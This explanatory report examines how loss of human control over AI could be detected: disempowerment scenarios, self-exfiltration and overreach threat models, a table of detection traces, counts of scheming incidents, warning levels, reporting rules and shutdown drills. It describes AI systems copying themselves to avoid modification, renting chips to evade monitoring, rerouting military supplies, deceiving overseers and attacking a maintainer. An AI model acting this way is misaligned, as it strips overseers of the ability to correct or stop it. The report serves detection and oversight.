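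The critic also argues that gradual problems give people time to understand and respond to them, with powerful AI to help. This continuity argument assumes that people can tell the problem is growing. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that, because the process weakens the institutions people would use to correct course. The critic later built a stronger version of the scenario and found it more convincing than expected. In that version, about 20 AI developers compete, and customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the danger. People could learn the truth, but most choose not to, and those who want truthful AI become a shrinking minority.

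Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different criticism that supports the objection. He argues that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the decline worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as organised resistance. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Writers have already gone on strike over AI, and many workers now at risk are skilled professionals who may be better at organising. Jedlička therefore thinks a smooth, unopposed slide into powerlessness is unlikely. He also expects the United States, Europe and China to adopt AI at different speeds, so one region might see another's mistakes.

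If he is right, conflict would be a trace that is hard to miss, but it would not necessarily stop the process. In 1812 Parliament made breaking textile machines a capital crime, the government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites, and the machines stayed. The Luddites were also defending wages and jobs they could see disappearing. People who kept their income but lost their influence over laws and investment would have less obvious cause to riot.

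### What continuity can still offer

Smooth progress guarantees that weaker AI systems exist before stronger ones. Researchers with access to a weaker system can test whether it deceives its users, resists correction or seeks more access than it needs, then see whether the next one does so more often. This prepares them for a dangerous system much better than having no experience with its predecessors.

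Tests of weaker systems are least informative about how systems behave after crossing a threshold. In the invented model, a system that wanted control could pass every test in year 5 and still refuse an order in year 6, after only a slight improvement. Christiano similarly argued that if people give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, then seeming nice becomes the best way for an influence-seeking system to gain influence.

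Smooth improvement in AI also doesn't show how much control people have handed over or whether they could take it back. Finding out would require measuring institutions as well as AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output, separately from labour and capital, along with the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems make and the complexity of legislation. They admit that nobody yet knows how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, or where the tipping points are. Legislation can also become more complex for reasons unrelated to AI.

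Work on measuring this has barely begun. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes the first systematic large-scale study of disempowerment in people's real conversations with AI assistants. The study found assistants writing complete scripts for personal decisions, which users seemed to follow word for word. The potential for disempowerment grew over time in user feedback data, though the researchers could not say why. They studied whether individuals were losing their own judgement, not whether anyone could still overrule the systems that help run a bank or a ministry. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes a scale from 0 to 1 for humanity's effective influence, but only as conceptual shorthand, and deciding which kinds of influence to count is partly a moral question.

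Even a good measure might not show whether control has changed hands when AI's share of the work is near a threshold. If a yearly survey estimated AI's share of the work in payments at 49 per cent, give or take 5 points, officials in the invented model could not tell whether their government was still in control.

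## What would have to be watched for the traces to be read in time?

If officials cannot tell from a survey whether their government still controls its payments, they need evidence that is much more likely to appear during a seizure of control than in ordinary business. A new server hall or a code name does not meet that standard during an investment boom. It would be stronger evidence if a company's directors had never met the investor whose instructions they follow, or if a bank could no longer make payments with its AI switched off. Either could still have an innocent explanation, but investigators would have far fewer to rule out.

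### What specialists would look for

To find out which observations might work, Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 people, including cybersecurity specialists, analysts who track nuclear programmes from public sources, human rights investigators and AI safety researchers. They promised the interviewees anonymity so that people who would not normally share their analysis could speak freely.

The researchers worked from two threat models. In the first, an agent escapes its developer and gathers resources. In their example, an agent in a company's research system expects that an upcoming evaluation will lead to its modification. Over several weeks, it submits normal-looking requests for more computing power and uses stolen credentials to copy itself to outside servers. By the time staff try to isolate it, several copies are running elsewhere. The copies later collect rewards that companies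 offer for reports of security flaws and use the money to buy more computing power.

In the second model, an institution deliberately gives an agent access, and the agent exceeds its role. A defence ministry puts an AI system in charge of military supplies. The system begins to reroute them according to its own view of the threats, and its explanations satisfy the officers who question it. After six months, they can hardly override it without disrupting operations. The ministry discovers the problem when front-line units run short during fighting.

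Bollinger and colleagues think the second danger is nearer, because AI systems can already do everything it requires. They cite an Amazon coding agent that was supposed to make a routine repair in December 2025 but instead deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. A gradual change in who supplies an army is much easier to miss than an outage like that.

The table lists their 12 traces, with their ratings of how feasible each is to observe and how much it would help detection. The last column adds an ordinary explanation for each trace.

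| Trace | Feasibility | Value | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts that users share of AI systems disobeying or manipulating them | High | High | A malfunction or a faked screenshot |
| Work far more thorough than the task needs, or great skill spent on a trivial aim | High | High | A badly worded instruction |
| Network traffic to companies that sell inference | Medium | High | Any business that uses AI |
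| Plausible explanations that hide what a system is doing | Medium | High | A careless summary |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copies on other servers | Low (high with a regulator's access) | High | Backups |
| Procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings | High | Medium | A change of policy |
| Activity in public code, including leaked passwords | High | Medium | Careless programmers |
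| Reports in AI incident databases | High | Medium | Accidents |
| Security records of AI suppliers | Medium | Medium | A badly run supplier |
| Habits in how agents set up websites and servers | Medium | Medium | Agents doing legitimate work |
| Strange routes to a decision, or attacks carried out without outside help | Medium | Medium | Faulty software or a skilled hacker |
| Activity that never pauses | Medium | Low | A scheduled program |

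Only the first two traces rate high on both counts, and they concern behaviour rather than equipment. One interviewee explained the second by saying that a human attacker might disguise a single function in a program, because that is enough, while an autonomous AI might disguise the whole program.

The attack on RubyGems fits this description well. Researchers noticed that hundreds of malicious packages had been used to collect public information, and the mismatch puzzled them. The trace was visible, but only someone who already knew what it might mean could have used it.

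The interviewees disagreed about how useful it is to monitor network traffic. A cybersecurity director called it "the single most reliable detection strategy available today", because only a few companies run the most capable models. A software engineer thought it "futile" to look for technical differences between agents and people, since agents increasingly use the same devices and websites.

The director's own figures suggest that an escaped agent could avoid the monitoring by renting chips. He put the minimum for running a leading model at eight to sixteen chips. At the $60 a day per chip assumed earlier, an agent that had copied itself could rent sixteen for $960 a day, and it would then send no requests to a company that sells inference. The cloud company would know about the rental but would have no obvious reason to question it.

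Even very good monitoring of infrastructure would help little against an authorised system. The ministry's supply system uses accounts that the ministry gave it and does not break in, rent servers or copy itself, so none of its connections looks out of place. Outsiders could instead look for consequences, such as contracts shifting to fewer suppliers or spending that no longer matches a stated plan. Public records of contracts and spending often go back decades, which gives analysts a baseline, but a new minister could cause the same changes. Only people inside the ministry could check whether the system still did what its commanders intended.

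The evidence behind the ratings is thin. Bollinger and colleagues had no confirmed case to test the list against, spent only twelve weeks on the project, and relied on three interviews to assess the behavioural traces and four for the infrastructure. Security teams do not usually record whether an attack involved AI, so others have little data to check the list against.

The most informative data are the logs of what agents do. Developers and cloud companies hold these privately, and some business customers can have the logging switched off. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes a case that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November 2026, a few weeks after it happened. An agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. Nobody without access to OpenAI's records could have found a trace of this.

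### Counting what users report

Outsiders do have one plentiful source, the screenshots people post when an AI system misbehaves. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) used these posts to count incidents of scheming, which they define as covertly pursuing goals that differ from what users or developers intend. They work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that now runs a Loss of Control Observatory.

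The researchers collected about 3.4 million posts from the social network X between October 2025 and March 2026. Each post mentioned AI and some kind of problem, and included an image or a link to a conversation. A cheap language model discarded all but 183,420. A stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the rest from 0 to 9 on how convincingly they showed scheming or related behaviour. Of these, 895 scored at least 5, and merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

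To score 5, a post needed a transcript or screenshot of behaviour that looked covert or contrary to what people wanted and was probably not an ordinary mistake. So an agent that openly ignored an instruction could count. The score was 5 for 516 of the incidents, and none scored 9. The only one to score 8 involved an agent that offered code to matplotlib, a popular programming library, and published a blog post attacking the volunteer maintainer who rejected it.

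The scoring seems reasonably consistent. On 52 test posts, the model agreed with the joint judgement of two experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other. The researchers still could not rule out that some screenshots were faked or misunderstood.

The monthly count rose from 65 to 319, or 4.9-fold, while the number of posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold. A growing share of those posts therefore contained convincing evidence, which more discussion of AI would not explain by itself. But the rise does not show that the systems became more inclined to scheme. Developers released several agents with greater capabilities in those months, and more people may have used them for work where misbehaviour is easy to document. If three times as many people used agents and each was 1.6 times as likely to post good evidence, the count would rise 4.8-fold without any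 system behaving worse. To measure how often the systems scheme, the researchers would also need to know how many conversations went well, and only the AI companies know that.

The count has also fluctuated since then. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents in July, almost double June's number. If the observatory was still counting the same way, the monthly figure fell well below 319 by June and then recovered. The attack on Hugging Face was in the news in the second half of July, which may have made people more willing to post.

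According to Eastern Eye (2026), the observatory had recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026, most of them posted by software developers. An incident enters the database only if someone notices it, thinks it significant and reports it on X. The method is good at detecting behaviour that annoys users, who usually know which system was responsible. But it would miss a system that pleased everyone who used it, and an official who had stopped reading the drafts she signed would not notice anything to report.

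### Deciding when to worry

Somebody also has to put the signals together. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues designed their warning levels for this purpose at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Ritika Verma, one of the designers, says in the institute's *Q&A* that the levels should help policymakers identify when "to pause, take stock, and stage a calibrated intervention".

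The framework's indicators are unauthorised acquisition of resources, scheming, deception, manipulation, self-preservation, gradual drift in behaviour, and goals that worked in training but fail in new situations. Level 0 requires that nobody has observed any of them, even in tests. The framework cites systems that copied their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to outside servers and got round shutdown mechanisms, so the world was already past Level 0 when the framework appeared in February 2026.

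The levels help with recognition, because officials can agree in advance on what a piece of evidence means and what they will do about it, but they do not help with detection or attribution. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that companies quickly locked down their agents after the summer's incidents, but that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. If she is right, the official level could stay low because nobody has found the evidence that should raise it.

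A group would also have to meet regularly to apply the levels. The Oman Observer opinion article *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* proposes a weekly council where technical leaders from AI companies would review incidents and near misses with American intelligence and security officials. Such a council might have connected the attack on RubyGems in May with the messages that OpenAI's staff saw agents leaving each other in June, but only if OpenAI had thought the messages worth mentioning.

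### Who must report, and who may look

The European Union has the broadest legal powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to demand documents, test a model and order its developer to restrict or withdraw it. These powers help with recognition and attribution once the Commission has a reason to investigate, but for detection it depends largely on what developers and outside experts tell it. If an escaped copy were running on Northgate's servers, the Commission could test the original model thoroughly without learning that the copy existed.

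Two American states have narrower rules. Since January 2026, California has given developers of the largest models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. California's definition includes a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach hurt nobody, so it would probably not have qualified.

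State laws like these can speed up attribution, because the developer that files the report knows whose model it was, but they don't help the developer find the incident. If a 15-day limit had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to tell the Australian agency two weeks sooner than it did, but the 54 days between the breach and OpenAI's own record of it would have been the same. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that an emergency might require information within hours or even minutes.

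Embedded evaluators are outside specialists who work within an AI company and see its systems directly. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting them, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator with access to the logs could compare what an agent did with what anyone had asked it to do. That would help with detection, recognition and attribution, and no other arrangement described here covers all three.

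The commitments are voluntary, though, and outsiders who find a weakness may not get to check the fix, as METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI showed. Evaluators at a developer would also see little of what its models did inside a customer's organisation, where an authorised system might exceed its role.

Energy reporting covers buildings rather than models. EU rules require owners of data centres whose computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts to report their energy and water use every year. At the earlier figure of 1.5 kilowatts per chip, that is about 330 chips, so the rules would cover a 1,000-chip site that looks like a supermarket from above. The Texas survey's threshold was 25 MW, which is 50 times higher.

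These reports help detect sites that satellite analysts would miss, if the owners comply. They are slow, because a site that opens in January does not have to file its first full year of figures until May of the following year. They name the operator but not whoever instructs the operator, so they would add almost nothing to recognition, and Northgate could fill them in truthfully.

### Trying to run things without the AI

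In September 2026, according to Hindustan Times, a United Nations scientific panel described loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. This suggests that an organisation could test for it directly by switching the system off for a while and seeing whether its staff can carry on.

In December 2015, hackers took over the controls of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand, restoring power within about six hours. The companies could do this because the equipment still had manual switches and the staff still knew how to use them.

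The benefits ministry described earlier, where one official signs 400 AI drafts a week, could run such a test on purpose. Suppose a decision takes 45 minutes by hand and the ministry has kept three caseworkers. In a 40-hour week they could decide 160 claims. The minister could still order the system off, but the backlog would grow by 240 claims every week. With eight caseworkers, the ministry could decide about 427 claims a week and would not need the system.

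This test doesn't require knowing the system's goals. A ministry that fails it is equally dependent whether it lost its caseworkers to budget cuts or because the system kept advising that they were unnecessary. The test is also harder for a system to cheat than an unexpected order, because the result depends on how many people the ministry still employs and what they know. A system waiting for a better moment would obey the unexpected order. But a system with influence over the ministry could still advise that the drill was too expensive.

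Some industries practise parts of this for other reasons. Since January 2025, EU rules have required banks to have tested plans for leaving a critical technology supplier without disrupting their services. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of autopilot can weaken their skills. The AI Act will also require that people can override or stop high-risk AI systems. But a stop button shows little about how the organisation would manage without the system, and the same is true of OpenAI's Control Room. Governments and companies appear to have no general duty to practise working without AI.

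One reason to avoid testing a full shutdown is the harm it could do. In the hospital imagined in *Takeover Not Required*, AI saves an extra 100 lives a week, so a full day without it would mean about 14 more deaths. Managers could reasonably test one department at a time, or replace the system for a day with another supplier's. The replacement test would show less if both suppliers used the same underlying model.

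Testing organisations one at a time would also miss how they depend on each other. The Ukrainian crews needed working telephones and fuel for their vehicles. If AI systems ran a country's electricity, communications, payments and armed forces, people might be able to take back any one of these while the other three kept working, but not two at once. They might need to take back any of 15 combinations of the four, and a government that tested each of the four separately would have tried only four of the 15.
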